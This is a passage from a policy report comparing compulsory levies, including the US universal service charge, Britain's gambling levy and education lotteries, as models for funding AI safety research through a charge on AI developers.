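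Revenue from the American charge has so far not collapsed as it did for Canada's blank-CD levy, because the FCC can raise the rate every quarter and people still need telephones. This has protected the recipients' income very well, but the money comes from people who still pay for ordinary calls, including many older people. Extending the charge to internet access would probably bring the rate below 10%. The FCC has been reluctant to do this because it would raise the price of home internet. Internet providers would rather that large online companies paid, which would probably take a new law.

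### FCC v. Consumers' Research

Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit, and several other parties challenged the charge, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax. Under what American courts call the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing this test since 1935. Consumers' Research argued that for a tax, Congress should also have to set a rate, a cap or some other objective limit, which the 1996 Act does not do. It also objected that the FCC had in turn handed its power to a private company.

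Two federal appeals courts rejected these arguments. In July 2024 a third, the Fifth Circuit, accepted them by nine votes to seven. It held that the two delegations together were unlawful, without deciding whether either would have been unlawful alone.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 27 June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, refused to create a stricter test for taxes. She reasoned that a numerical limit might achieve nothing, since even an absurdly high cap would satisfy the rule that Consumers' Research wanted. The majority found enough guidance in the Act's requirement that contributions be "sufficient" to support universal service. It read this to mean that the FCC must raise enough for the programs and no more. The Act also specifies whom the programs should serve, and directs the FCC to favour services that most households already buy and that are essential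 to education, health or safety.

The majority found the private company's role an easier question. The company makes forecasts and collects the charge, but the FCC sets the rules, approves the rate, can change the forecasts and hears appeals. The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combined approach, reasoning that two lawful arrangements don't become unlawful when Congress and an agency use them together.

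Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. They argued that the word "sufficient" does little to limit the tax, because the FCC has a large say in what universal service includes and can raise the tax by enlarging the program. In their view, this leaves voters unable to tell which elected official to blame for their phone bills. Gorsuch thought Congress could easily fix this by setting a rate or a cap itself.

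The majority's reading works fairly well for telephones, because the FCC can compare what a rural connection costs with what a household can afford. Deciding how much AI safety research is "sufficient" would be much harder. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might say tens of billions of dollars a year, and a sceptic might say zero. A levy that covers a regulator's own costs, as New York's assessment does, has a more natural limit. If Congress created a research levy, it would be wise to write a maximum rate or amount into the statute. Supporters would give up very little, and the cap would answer the dissenters' main objection.

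The decision also makes it legally safer for a federal agency to have a private non-profit run a levy, as long as the agency keeps the final say. But this is awkward for research, because the agency could then overrule the non-profit on which studies to fund.

### Paying for speech that the payers dislike

Unlike the telephone charge, which pays for connections, a levy for research would pay for speech, including publications that describe the payers' products as dangerous. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people pay for other people's speech. Many of the leading cases on this limit are about food advertising.

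In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the Agriculture Department charge California fruit growers for shared advertising. The growers were already part of a heavily regulated scheme for selling their fruit jointly, and the advertising was a small part of it. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the court ruled six to three against a charge of up to one cent a pound on mushroom producers. The charge paid for promotion, mostly advertisements for mushrooms in general, but United Foods wanted customers to think its own brand was better. The court sided with the company because there was no wider regulatory scheme and the charge existed mainly to pay for speech.

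Cattle farmers then tried the same argument in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005). They paid $1 for each animal sold, which funded advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some of them wanted to promote American beef rather than beef from anywhere. They lost six to three because the court decided that the advertisements were the government's own speech. Governments can use compulsory charges to pay for their own messages, even unpopular ones, and the Agriculture Department had the final say over every word of these advertisements. The dissenters objected that viewers would never have guessed the message was the government's, since the advertisements carried the name of America's beef producers.

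A later case shows how much this depends on official control. Ranchers in Montana objected to paying for advertisements by the state's beef council, a private body, and a federal court stopped the council from using their money without their consent. The Agriculture Department then signed an agreement giving the department power over the council's messages, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that messages under this arrangement were government speech.

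If Congress charged AI developers for a fund that paid universities and non-profits to test models and publish the results, a developer could sue as United Foods did. The government could defend the levy under *Johanns* only if officials controlled what the researchers published. That would be the easiest way to make the levy constitutional, but it would defeat much of the levy's purpose, because researchers who need a department's approval for every paper aren't independent.

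A better defence would be to make the research part of a wider system of regulation, as the fruit growers' advertising was. If developers had to obtain a licence, submit to tests and report incidents, a charge for the studies that regulators rely on would look much less like a charge for speech. But this argument is weaker than it was in 1997. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court stopped public employers from charging non-members for union representation. It held that the government can force people to pay for speech only if it has a compelling purpose and shows that it couldn't achieve that purpose in a way that restricts speech significantly less. Preventing catastrophic accidents is probably a compelling purpose, but a developer would say that the government could have paid for the research out of ordinary taxes.

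Allocating the money neutrally should also help a levy survive in court. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), the Supreme Court let the University of Wisconsin charge students a fee that funded student groups, including ones whose politics some students objected to, provided that the university distributed the money without regard to viewpoint. An AI fund could choose projects by scientific merit and pay researchers on the same terms whether they expected to find a model safe or unsafe. A fund that supported only critics of the industry would be vulnerable to a legal challenge and would probably produce worse research.

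Legislators could also separate testing from publishing. Running a test is mostly conduct, not speech, so a levy that paid laboratories to test models and report to a regulator would be fairly safe legally. The regulator could publish the results as its own speech, but it could also withhold them, and the American testing center has already stopped publishing its research. Letting the researchers publish as well would protect the public better but add some legal risk.

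Paying the researchers from the general budget would be the safest choice legally, because taxpayers normally can't object to what government grants support. American universities regularly publish federally funded research that some taxpayers dislike. But the money would depend on an annual vote.

The closest American model may be the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a private non-profit that pays outside researchers to compare medical treatments. Part of its money comes from a federal fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own staff, and no court seems to have struck the fee down as compelled speech. Insurers have little reason to sue, though, because a study showing that an expensive drug works no better than a cheap one saves them money. AI developers would have more reason to sue, because they would often be paying for findings that reduce their sales.

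## Britain's gambling levy and the research it pays for

Since April 2025, British gambling companies have had to pay for research into the harm that gambling causes. Some of that research could lead to tighter rules on their products and advertising. The same companies used to give money voluntarily, which allows a fairly direct comparison between donations and a compulsory charge.

### Donations before 2025

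The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies in Great Britain, used to require each of them to give money every year to at least one organisation working on gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is in charge of gambling policy, wrote in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) that donations varied widely and many companies didn't pay their fair share. The four largest companies had publicly promised 1% of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back, and gave the vast majority of the money.

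Companies also chose who received the money. The main recipient was GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, publicity campaigns and research. But in 2020 the industry's trade body gave £10 million directly to two other charities, YGAM and GamCare, to teach young people about gambling.

GambleAware received about £47 million in 2022/23 and spent about £9 million on research. Britain's public research councils awarded about £3 million for gambling research in the five years from 2019. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University who studies online gambling, called GambleAware "the gambling version of the Economic and Social Research Council" in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). Much of the field therefore depended on one charity, whose funding came mostly from four companies.

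Campaigners thought this dependence had shaped the questions researchers asked. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education that the industry was more comfortable with studies that looked for the cause of harm in the gambler, such as an existing illness or a fault in the brain, than with studies of advertising and addictive products. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths who co-wrote a 2014 study calling for a statutory levy, said that research on "problem gamblers" and "responsible gambling" had framed the issue in a way that suited the industry.

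GambleAware said it was independent and that donors had no say in what it commissioned. This may well be true of individual grants, and none of these critics described a company blocking a study. But a charity with four main donors has a reason to avoid annoying them even if they never ask for anything. An evaluator who hopes to see an AI developer's next model has a similar reason. DCMS wrote only of a "perception" that the industry had too much influence. Nobody seems to have measured how different funding would have changed the topics studied.

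There is better evidence that industry money put researchers off. McAlaney knew very good behavioural psychologists who would never go near gambling research because of the risk to their reputations. The remark seems credible because it rather helps the case for tougher rules on past industry funding, which McAlaney was arguing against. But DCMS also blamed the subject's low status for the small number of researchers, who came from a narrow range of disciplines.

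### The statutory levy

Parliament had given ministers the power to impose a levy in the Gambling Act 2005, but they didn't use it for almost twenty years. The regulations that finally did so took effect on 6 April 2025. *Statutory gambling levy*, DCMS's guidance, gives these rates:

| Type of licence | Levy |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% of yield |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% of yield |
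| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres, bingo halls | 0.2% of yield |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gambling machine suppliers | 0.1% of yield |
| Charity lotteries | 0.1% of what remains after prizes and good causes |

The National Lottery is exempt because it has its own legal framework and already contributes to the same causes.

Online companies pay a higher rate because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and because physical premises cost more to run. An online casino with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million, while a chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £500,000.

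The Gambling Commission invoices companies based on their previous year's yield, and they must pay by 1 October. A company that pays late or not at all could lose its licence, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission to publish first invoices for new statutory levy*. This threat is much stronger than the penalties in New York's law on AI developers. Companies can still donate to charities they prefer, but donations don't reduce what they owe the public fund, according to MediaWrites' *Gambling Commission issues new guidance on the statutory levy*.

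The government has assigned half of the levy's income to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, though the law does not fix these shares. NHS England and health bodies in Scotland and Wales manage the treatment share. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, handles prevention in England. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the research councils, and the Gambling Commission keeps a small part for studies related to its own work.

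Some of the treatment money probably replaces existing public spending. The NHS was already running fifteen specialist gambling clinics in England for about £7 million a year, and DCMS expected the levy to cover them. That £7 million is about an eighth of the levy's first-year income for treatment. The research money can replace less existing spending because the research councils had been spending so little on gambling.

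### Who can change the rate and the split

Changing the levy rates requires new regulations. The Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport must consult the Gambling Commission, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the text, as they did for *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (vLex, 2025).

Changing the split is much easier, because the regulations don't set it. The 2005 Act requires only that the Commission spend the money on matters related to gambling addiction, other harm from gambling or the objectives of gambling regulation, and that the Secretary of State and the Treasury consent. Ministers could apparently cut the research share from 20% to 5%, or even spend everything on treatment, without asking Parliament. They might be tempted to spend everything on treatment if clinics had long waiting lists.

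A Levy Board monitors the system and recommends how to distribute the money. Its ten members all hold their seats because of their jobs, according to SBC News' *DCMS updates governance remit of new UK gambling levy* (2025). They are officials from the British, Scottish and Welsh governments. The chair is DCMS's director of sport and gambling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Levy Advisory Group and Gambling Levy Programme Board*. Gambling companies have no seat, but the chair is also responsible for sport, which has an interest in the gambling industry's prosperity because some clubs earn money from gambling sponsors.

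During the consultation, public health organisations questioned whether DCMS and the Treasury should have final approval and asked for the health department to have a more prominent role on the board. The government gave the health department a seat but left final approval with DCMS and the Treasury, as set out in the 2005 Act. It has promised to review the levy, including how the money is split, by 2030.

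### Income above the forecast

The government wanted the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. Its first proposed rates, including 1% for online companies and 0.4% for casinos and betting shops, would have raised about £84 million, so it increased them slightly. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). This was at least a fifth more than the forecast and about two and a half times what GambleAware had received in 2022/23.

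Growth in online casinos probably explains part of the surplus. Their yield rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026, while online betting fell 6.6% (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). The whole market grew by 4.4% (Dawson, 2026, *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). At the levy's 1.1% rate, online casinos alone would owe about £63 million, more than half of the levy's first-year income. The fund therefore depends heavily on one product, and its income will fall if the research it pays for leads to rules that reduce players' losses at online casinos.

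A separate tax may shrink the levy's base sooner. In April 2026 the government raised the duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% of yield. Some casino brands have since left Britain, according to IBTimes UK's *What Happens to Your Online Casino Balance When a Brand Quits Britain* (2026). A casino with £100 million of yield now owes £40 million in duty and £1.1 million for the levy, so the levy gives it little reason to leave. The fund loses income if customers move to unlicensed sites, but not if they move to other licensed ones. Because the levy is based on the previous year's yield, any loss will first appear in the payments due in October 2027.

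### UKRI's research programme

Britain chose an existing body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), to distribute the research money. UKRI already had experts to review applications and a reputation that didn't depend on gambling. In the government's consultation, 93% of respondents who answered the question supported giving UKRI the job, though some worried that it would favour universities over charities and grassroots groups.

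UKRI has a budget of about £20 million to £25 million a year until 2030, at least twice what GambleAware spent on research in 2022/23. By August 2026 it had funded:

- an evidence centre led by Heather Wardle at the University of Glasgow, for which the call for applications had set a limit of £10 million over five years;
- 19 partnerships between universities, charities and public services, each costing up to £100,000 in the first phase, according to Grants Online Local's *Research Fundinging into Gambling Harms (UK)*;
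- 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, each costing up to £50,000;
- five fellowships, four of them on questions for government departments or the Gambling Commission.

Excluding the fellowships, these awards cost at most about £13.5 million over several years, while the programme's budget is at least £20 million a year. UKRI plans much larger awards, with up to £5 million each for some of the partnerships from September 2027 and up to £2 million per project through its *Gambling harms research grants*, starting by October 2027. The biggest projects will therefore begin about two years after companies first paid the levy.

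This delay is understandable in a field with few researchers. UKRI had to find out what was already known and persuade people from other subjects to join, and it could have wasted a lot of money by spending the full budget at once. But the slow start leaves the programme open to the argument French ministers used against the film fund, that unspent money is spare.

Judging by their titles, several of the funded reviews concern the industry's conduct or the rules it faces, including marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and the commercial causes of harm. Others deal with individuals, with topics such as sleep, relapse and neurodivergence. This mix partly answers the complaint that industry money favours studies of individual gamblers, but it is too early to judge the research itself.

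UKRI chooses the projects, but the government has some influence over the direction of the work. The evidence centre must pass a formal review timed to match the levy's financial cycle. Its continued funding depends partly on "alignment with the evolving national strategy on gambling harms", according to UKRI's call for applications. A centre whose findings embarrassed ministers could be at a disadvantage in that review, depending on how UKRI's officials interpret the phrase.

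### Researchers and industry money

UKRI's first call for the centre, in June 2025, caused a row. The call described partnerships with organisations outside universities as essential and listed industry among them. Prochaska said the themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". UKRI revised the call seven times in less than two months. It explained that "industry" meant business in general and that applicants did not have to work with gambling companies.

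Under the present rules, a company that pays the levy can't receive research funding from the programme or contribute to the cost of a project. UKRI also doesn't expect researchers to hold such a company's money at the same time as a grant. Researchers normally can't work with the gambling industry either, but UKRI can approve limited exceptions in advance, for example if a study needs a company's data. Even then, the company can't fund or co-write the study, and the researchers must declare the contact and pass an ethical review.

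The exception for data is sensible, since the companies have the best records of how people gamble online. But applicants must also provide letters of support from whoever controls the data they have arranged to use. The levy doesn't give researchers a right of access, so a company could refuse to write a letter for one it distrusts. AI evaluators have the same difficulty getting access to unreleased models.

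The rules don't exclude researchers who took industry money in the past. Cassidy said it was good practice for researchers to wait five years after taking industry money, and others proposed a ban of at least three years, as in some tobacco research. McAlaney replied that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received money from GambleAware. A ban would have stopped nearly all established scholars from continuing their work. Times Higher Education also quotes UKRI as replying that its independent reviewers would examine every application and that it had processes for managing conflicts from earlier funding.

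McAlaney was probably right about a general ban in 2025, when newcomers could not have replaced the whole field at once. But UKRI could have kept past recipients off the panels that choose projects, or phased in a waiting period as more people entered the field. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy if almost everyone has the same conflict.

Prochaska also objected that researchers could still work with organisations that gambling companies fund. UKRI's ban on money from companies that pay the levy doesn't fully address this, since a charity can take industry money without being a gambling company. Checking every partner's finances would take a lot of work, but asking about recent donors on the application form would catch most cases.

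### The changeover

The government told companies to keep giving at their existing level until the levy began, so that treatment wouldn't stop. It also dropped a plan to phase in the rates over three years. But the levy's first payments weren't due until October 2025, and LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) reported that distribution would start only in April 2026. GambleAware planned to close in 2026.

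The changeover seems to have been easier for large charities than for small ones. GamCare, which runs support services for gamblers, had built up reserves of £16 million by the end of 2025/26, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026). A small group with only a few months' reserves would have found the wait harder.

LabourList also reported that the first prevention round had shut out some independent charities with a public health approach, which feared that the old system would continue under another name. In November 2026 OHID added seven organisations to its list, bringing the total to 40, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One of the seven was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide. The awards covered a two-year period that had started seven months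 earlier.

*OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026) lists the largest of the provisional awards, which total £39.7 million. GamCare received just over £4 million and YGAM £3 million. Together with Chapter One, Betknowmore, Waythrough and Gamban, they account for about 47% of the total. GamCare and YGAM are the two charities that shared the trade body's £10 million in 2020.

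These figures give some support to the fear that established recipients would keep their position. But organisations with trained staff and working services were also the safest choice for a department that had to spend the money quickly. The fear will have more support if the smaller groups don't get a larger share in 2028.

Charities have also lost some of their role in research. They could not lead the evidence centre. Organisations that don't normally qualify for UKRI money, such as charities and businesses, can together claim no more than 30% of a project's cost. By contrast, GambleAware used to commission studies from research companies as well as universities. UKRI answers that charities can be partners or co-leaders, which gives them a say in the project but leaves the university in charge of the grant.

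### Objections from the companies

The proposed way of charging was supported by 24% of industry respondents, compared with 60% of public health bodies and treatment providers. The industry's most practical complaint was about paying twice. A casino needs a gambling licence and often a separate one for its machines, and under the first proposal it would have paid a higher rate on the machine licence than on the gambling itself. The government cut the rate for machine licences to 0.1%. It couldn't exempt them because the 2005 Act requires every licence holder to pay. Charity lotteries were refused an exemption for the same reason.

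The four largest companies objected to a plan to charge them the full 1% immediately while everyone else's rate rose over three years, because it would have penalised them for their earlier generosity. The government agreed that this was potentially unfair and set the same rate for every holder of the same type of licence. It also noted that mergers could have made a legal definition of the "largest four" out of date. A list of named AI developers could become outdated in the same way.

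Companies also wanted seats on the Levy Board and its advisory group. They argued that they had useful expertise and that a group without them would be biased against gambling. The government kept them off both. This seems right for decisions about money, since companies can offer their expertise in public consultations, like everyone else.

Critics from several sides asked how the government had arrived at £90 million to £100 million. DCMS said it had looked at the cost of similar work in other areas of health, because there wasn't enough evidence to calculate how much was needed to address gambling harm. Many campaigners thought the sum was too small and wanted the industry to pay for all the harm it caused, but the government said it couldn't estimate that cost well enough to recover it.

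New Zealand tries harder to link its levy to harm. It calculates the levy for four gambling sectors from the cost of its problem gambling strategy and the number of people who seek help because of each sector's products. This method counts only people who ask for help, and the British evidence suggests that most people with a gambling problem don't. It would be even less useful for a danger that hasn't yet produced any victims.

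## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Twelve levies have enough history to compare. Seven are still in force, including Spain's, which lapsed for more than five years. New York's assessment on AI developers has raised no money yet, so it has no record to compare.

| Levy and years | Base | Collector | Allocator | Highest known and latest income | Overhead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
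| Argentina, public-domain fee, 1958– | Theatre tickets, broadcasters' music bills, book prices | Mostly collecting societies | Board of the state arts fund | 51.9m pesos (2015); 74.6m pesos (first half of 2018) | 60% to 86% of income by Marzetti's summary; 36% to 64% counting only operating costs | Survived an attempt to close the fund |
| Italy, public-domain fee, 1941–1996 (from 1925 by some accounts) | Performances, broadcasts, books | Probably the authors' society | The state and writers' welfare funds | 44m lire (1948) | Unknown | Repealed, reason unclear |
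| France, public-domain fee, 1956–c. 1976 | Royalties on works out of copyright | Writers' society | National literature fund | Unknown | Unknown | Gave way to two new taxes |
| Brazil, public-domain fee, 1973–1983 | Books, tickets, records | National Copyright Council | State copyright fund | Unknown | Unknown | Collapsed after a publishers' campaign |
| Mexico, public-domain fee, 1963–1993 | Takings | Unknown | Education ministry | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently dropped in a copyright reform |
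| Britain, cinema levy, 1950–1985 | Cinema tickets | Customs and Excise, from 1957 | British Film Fund Agency, by formula | £3.75m planned for 1957; a few million in the early 1980s | Unknown | Abolished |
| France, film taxes, 1948– | Cinema tickets, later television, video and streaming | CNC and the tax authorities | CNC | €785m (2025 forecast) | Unknown | In force, but the state has taken €840m of reserves |
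| Spain, copying levy, 1993–2011 and 2017– | Blank media and devices | Collecting societies | Collecting societies | About €115m before abolition; no recent total | 10% at one society | Abolished, then restored |
| Canada, copying levy, 1998– | Blank discs | Musicians' collective | The same collective, in fixed shares | C$38m (2004); C$417,000 (2024) | About C$1m a year (2017 estimate) | In force, with almost no income |
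| EU, platform fee, 2023– | Monthly users, with a cap based on profit | European Commission | European Commission | €58.2m (for 2025); €42.9m (for 2027) | Pays for supervisory staff by design | In force, with appeals pending |
| US, universal service charge, 1998– | Revenue from interstate and international calls | Private non-profit | The same non-profit, under FCC rules | About $8bn a year | Unknown | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
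| Britain, gambling levy, 2025– | Customers' losses | Gambling Commission | Public bodies, in shares set by ministers | Just under £120m (first year) | Unknown | In force, with a review due by 2030 |

### Who ran the levies

About half of the levies had one body collect the money and another spend it, but this separation doesn't seem to have protected them. Britain's cinema levy was one of the clearest examples. The customs service collected the money and a separate agency paid it out by formula, but Parliament still abolished the levy. France's CNC does most of the collecting and spending itself, helps write the laws on its own taxes, and is the richest of the cultural funds.

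Separation didn't keep costs down either. Private societies do most of the collecting for Argentina's arts fund, yet the fund spent more on its own operations than on artists in every year from 2005 to 2015.

A levy was much easier to run when the collector already had a reason to bill the payers. Argentine radio stations pay because the fee arrives with their ordinary music bill. The Fondo Nacional de las Artes says its rules also give it the powers of the national tax agency, but it has recovered very little from debtors through the courts. Britain's Gambling Commission can take away the licence of a company that doesn't pay. Brazil's copyright council had no similar power over publishers, so it had to demand that they ask permission and open their accounts, which helped to turn them against it.

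Giving one body both jobs caused problems mainly when it had to make decisions that affected its own income. Spain's collecting societies decide which buyers are exempt. Canada's collective decides whether to keep collecting a levy that may cost more than it raises, and the tribunal that sets the rate has refused to overrule it. The EU's top court accepted the Spanish arrangement on condition that buyers could appeal to someone independent. Providing that right of appeal is probably cheaper than setting up a second body.

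The power to set the rate seems to matter more than either job. Argentina's fund sets its own rates below a ceiling, so it can raise them to try to cover higher costs. The European Commission estimates its own costs and bills companies for them, but it must return any surplus.

### Who captured them

Payers of compulsory levies rarely gained control of the money, and more often got the rules changed so that they owed less. Video platforms in France won a 66% discount that nobody had justified with data, and Brazil's publishers got the whole fee abolished. Gambling companies could choose which charities to support before 2025 because neither the amount nor the destination of their payments was fixed. French cinemas and television channels get back much of what they pay, but that is the declared purpose of the taxes.

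A meeting in Geneva in April 1982 shows how this kind of bargaining works. WIPO and UNESCO had asked a committee of experts to write guidelines for public-domain fees (committee report in WIPO's *Le Droit d'auteur*, 1982). Associations of publishers, broadcasters, film distributors and record producers all opposed the fees. The international writers' federation PEN supported them, and its representative also spoke for the society that had collected France's fee. The European Broadcasting Union complained that the committee's instructions didn't let members discuss whether such fees were a good idea.

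The record producers added that if governments insisted on a fee, it should cover only works whose copyright expired after the law took effect. By their own account, nearly 95% of classical recordings were of works already in the public domain, so this would have exempted almost all of them. The committee refused and offered only a delay of two or three years for copies already on the market. But it agreed unanimously that nobody should need permission to use an old work. Requiring permission was the rule that copyright specialists had most disliked in Brazil. The payers' associations had little influence over whether there should be a fee and somewhat more over its terms.

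Large recipients did well because they met the published criteria best. The British cinema formula paid according to box-office takings, so American studios with hit films received most of the money. Officials who choose recipients by judgement can also concentrate funding. For example, six established organisations received about 47% of the first awards for preventing gambling harm. But a formula's bias is visible in advance, and legislators can correct it by changing who qualifies.

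Marzetti argues that staff and collecting societies captured most of the benefit in Argentina, and the payroll figures support the claim about staff. Across the cases, though, national treasuries have taken the most money. French ministers took reserves from the film fund, and the Spanish government cut compensation for copying to a small fraction of what the levy had raised. It may be unfair to call the French withdrawals capture, because the national auditors agreed that some of the reserves were unjustified.

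Who sits on a board seems to be a poor guide to whether it has been captured. Telephone companies sit on the board of the non-profit that runs the American charge, alongside schools and libraries that receive the money. The lawsuit against the charge was about who may impose a tax, and nobody in the case seems to have shown that the directors were enriching their own organisations. The FCC makes the final decisions, so the directors have little power to favour those organisations.

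### What made income unstable

A shrinking levy base did the most lasting damage, but its effect depended on how the law set the charge. Canada's levy is a fixed sum per disc, so its income disappeared as people stopped buying discs. The American telephone charge is set to meet a budget, so a shrinking base has raised the rate instead of reducing the fund. Raising the rate works only while people keep buying the product, so it couldn't have saved Canada's levy.

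Governments sometimes erode their own revenue base. American states run lotteries, and many reserve the profits for schools. After the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting in 2018, states began to legalise it at different times. *Gambling with State Budgets* (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues, 2026) compares the change in lottery profits after legalisation with the trend in states that had not yet legalised betting, using data for 42 states from 2012 to 2023.

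A full year of legal sports betting reduced a state's lottery profits by 10% to 13%. The effect was small at first, which may be why earlier short-run studies found none, but the loss then persisted for years. States keep a much larger share of each dollar spent on lottery tickets than of each dollar bet on sports. In the 2024 fiscal year they earned $29.7 billion from lotteries and about $2.8 billion from taxes on sports betting, so a 10% fall across all lotteries would cost them slightly more than the new taxes brought in. The estimated effect on combined revenue is negative but imprecise. The study assumes that lottery profits would otherwise have moved in parallel in states with and without legal betting, which looks reasonable because they did so before 2018.

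Ministers have caused the most abrupt falls in funding. In Spain, a single decree cut compensation for private copying by about 96%. Canada's levy income fell by the same proportion over around fifteen years because people stopped buying discs. A broad tax base does not remove the political risk. The French film fund's mix of taxes protected it in the pandemic, but the healthy balance that resulted attracted the finance ministry's attention.

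Caps and loss-making payers have threatened income less than one might expect. Under the EU's profit cap, other companies cover the loss-makers' share, and the Commission has collected its money every year. The French proposals would instead cap what the fund may keep, and the state would take the rest.

### What ended them

No court has ended any of these levies for good. European judges annulled the method of calculating one fee but kept the fee itself, and their objection to Spain's payments from the state budget led Spain to bring back its levy. Canadian judges did more damage by ruling that the levy there couldn't cover MP3 players, which left it tied to a product in decline. Ministers and legislators ended all six levies that stopped, including Spain's.

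France probably ended its public-domain fee because it raised little money, and Italy may have ended its fee for the same reason. But Canada's levy survives even though it brings in about 1% of what it once did, partly because it is now too small for anyone to bother opposing. Industrial decline weakened the British cinema levy, but the French ticket tax survived a 54% fall in admissions, and the telephone charge has survived the decline of long-distance calling.

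Waste is an even worse predictor of whether a levy survives. Argentina's fee still exists despite its fund's high running costs, while Britain's levy ended even though it divided its money by a formula that can't have cost much to apply. The British levy's defects were in who received the money, and ministers could have fixed them by tightening the definition of a British film.

Public hostility helped end the Spanish levy. It wasn't needed to end the levy in Brazil, where the hostility came from a small group of publishers. Britain's levy seems to have attracted little public support or opposition.

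The six charges that ended each faced a government that wanted the charge gone and could remove it quickly, though this is less certain for Italy and Mexico, where little is known about motives. Most of the charges that survived did not face such a government. Spain and Argentina are the best pair to compare. In each country, a new government moved against the levy within three weeks of taking office. Spain's cabinet had a parliamentary majority and used a decree, so the change took effect two days later. Argentina's president had only a small minority in Congress and needed it to pass a very long bill, which gave artists time to protest and opponents something to bargain over.

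Opposition from those who paid also mattered. Argentine broadcasters, who pay most of the fee, don't seem to have campaigned against it, perhaps because it adds only a tenth to their music bill. British cinemas had lost the tax rebate that had persuaded them to accept the levy, so they supported ministers who wanted to deregulate the industry. If Argentine broadcasters had paid a twelfth of their revenue, they would probably have joined the opposition to the fee.

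### Does earmarked money add to the total?

A levy can raise as much as its designers hoped and still leave the recipients no better off. Suppose a state spends $1 billion of general revenue on schools, and a new lottery raises $100 million that the law reserves for them. The legislature can give the schools all $100 million and cut its own contribution to $900 million. This obeys the law, but the schools have the same budget as before, and the state has $100 million more for roads or tax cuts. The earmark would force legislators to spend more on schools than they wanted only if the lottery alone raised more than that amount, which is very unlikely.

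Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007) make the same point with a formal model in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*. In simplified form, legislators choose school spending K, other spending O and a tax rate t to win as much voter support as they can, subject to K + O = T(t) + L, where T(t) is tax revenue at that rate and L is lottery money. They do best when an extra dollar wins the same support whether they spend it on schools or on anything else, and when that gain equals the support they would lose by raising one more dollar in tax. L adds to the total they can spend but doesn't affect how they divide it, even if it is earmarked for schools.

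An earmark therefore matters only if it changes how much support there is for school spending. It could increase support if voters check whether legislators have kept their promise, or reduce it if voters hear "education lottery" and assume that the schools have enough money.

American lotteries are the standard test of whether earmarked money adds to spending, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others put them in the general budget. Many of the earlier studies compared states with and without education lotteries, or spending before and after a lottery began, and most found that little of the money added to school spending. One, from 1990, found that school spending in New Hampshire had stayed flat since its lottery began, after allowing for inflation and enrolment, and had fallen in Illinois and Michigan.

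Later work is more favourable to earmarking. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, found that a lottery dollar earmarked for schools raised school spending by about 36 cents more than one with no earmark, and by 60 cents more than one earmarked for something else. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed lottery states over time. Sixteen of the 38 then earmarked their profits for primary and secondary schools. They estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents where the profits went into the general budget. The districts spent at least 80% of the earmarked money they received on schools, or at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar. Novarro's 36 cents falls within the 20 to 40 cent gap between states with and without the earmark.

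Pantuosco and colleagues reached the opposite result in the same year. They compared neighbouring states, such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, in five regional groups between 1984 and 2001. Lottery money rarely had a significant effect on school spending where the law reserved it for schools, but it usually raised spending where the law didn't. This fits the idea that the earmark makes voters complacent. However, the sample was only twelve states, and Missouri and Washington switched systems during the period, Washington only in the last year. Evans and Zhang used many more states, so their estimate probably deserves more weight. It may still be too high if the states that chose to earmark were already more inclined to spend on schools.

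Substitution can also happen within the purpose that the law protects. *Supplement or Supplant?* (2020) compared changes in states that earmarked lottery money for higher education with changes in other states between 1990 and 2009. State funding for higher education rose by about 5% from the second year. But states cut grants for students from poorer families by about 12% and increased scholarships based on academic results, according to Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*. The researchers suspect that legislators were responding to better-off voters, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a research fund could increase total funding while governments dropped the least popular kind of work.

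Some legislatures try to stop earmarked money from replacing existing funding. When South Carolina set up its lottery in 2001, it required the money to "supplement not supplant" existing school funding. *Bombs away?* (Smith 2018) interprets this as a rule about education's share of the general budget. Such a rule is easy to check, but it lets school funding fall in a recession as long as the rest of the budget falls in proportion, and nobody can observe what the legislature would have spent on schools without the lottery.

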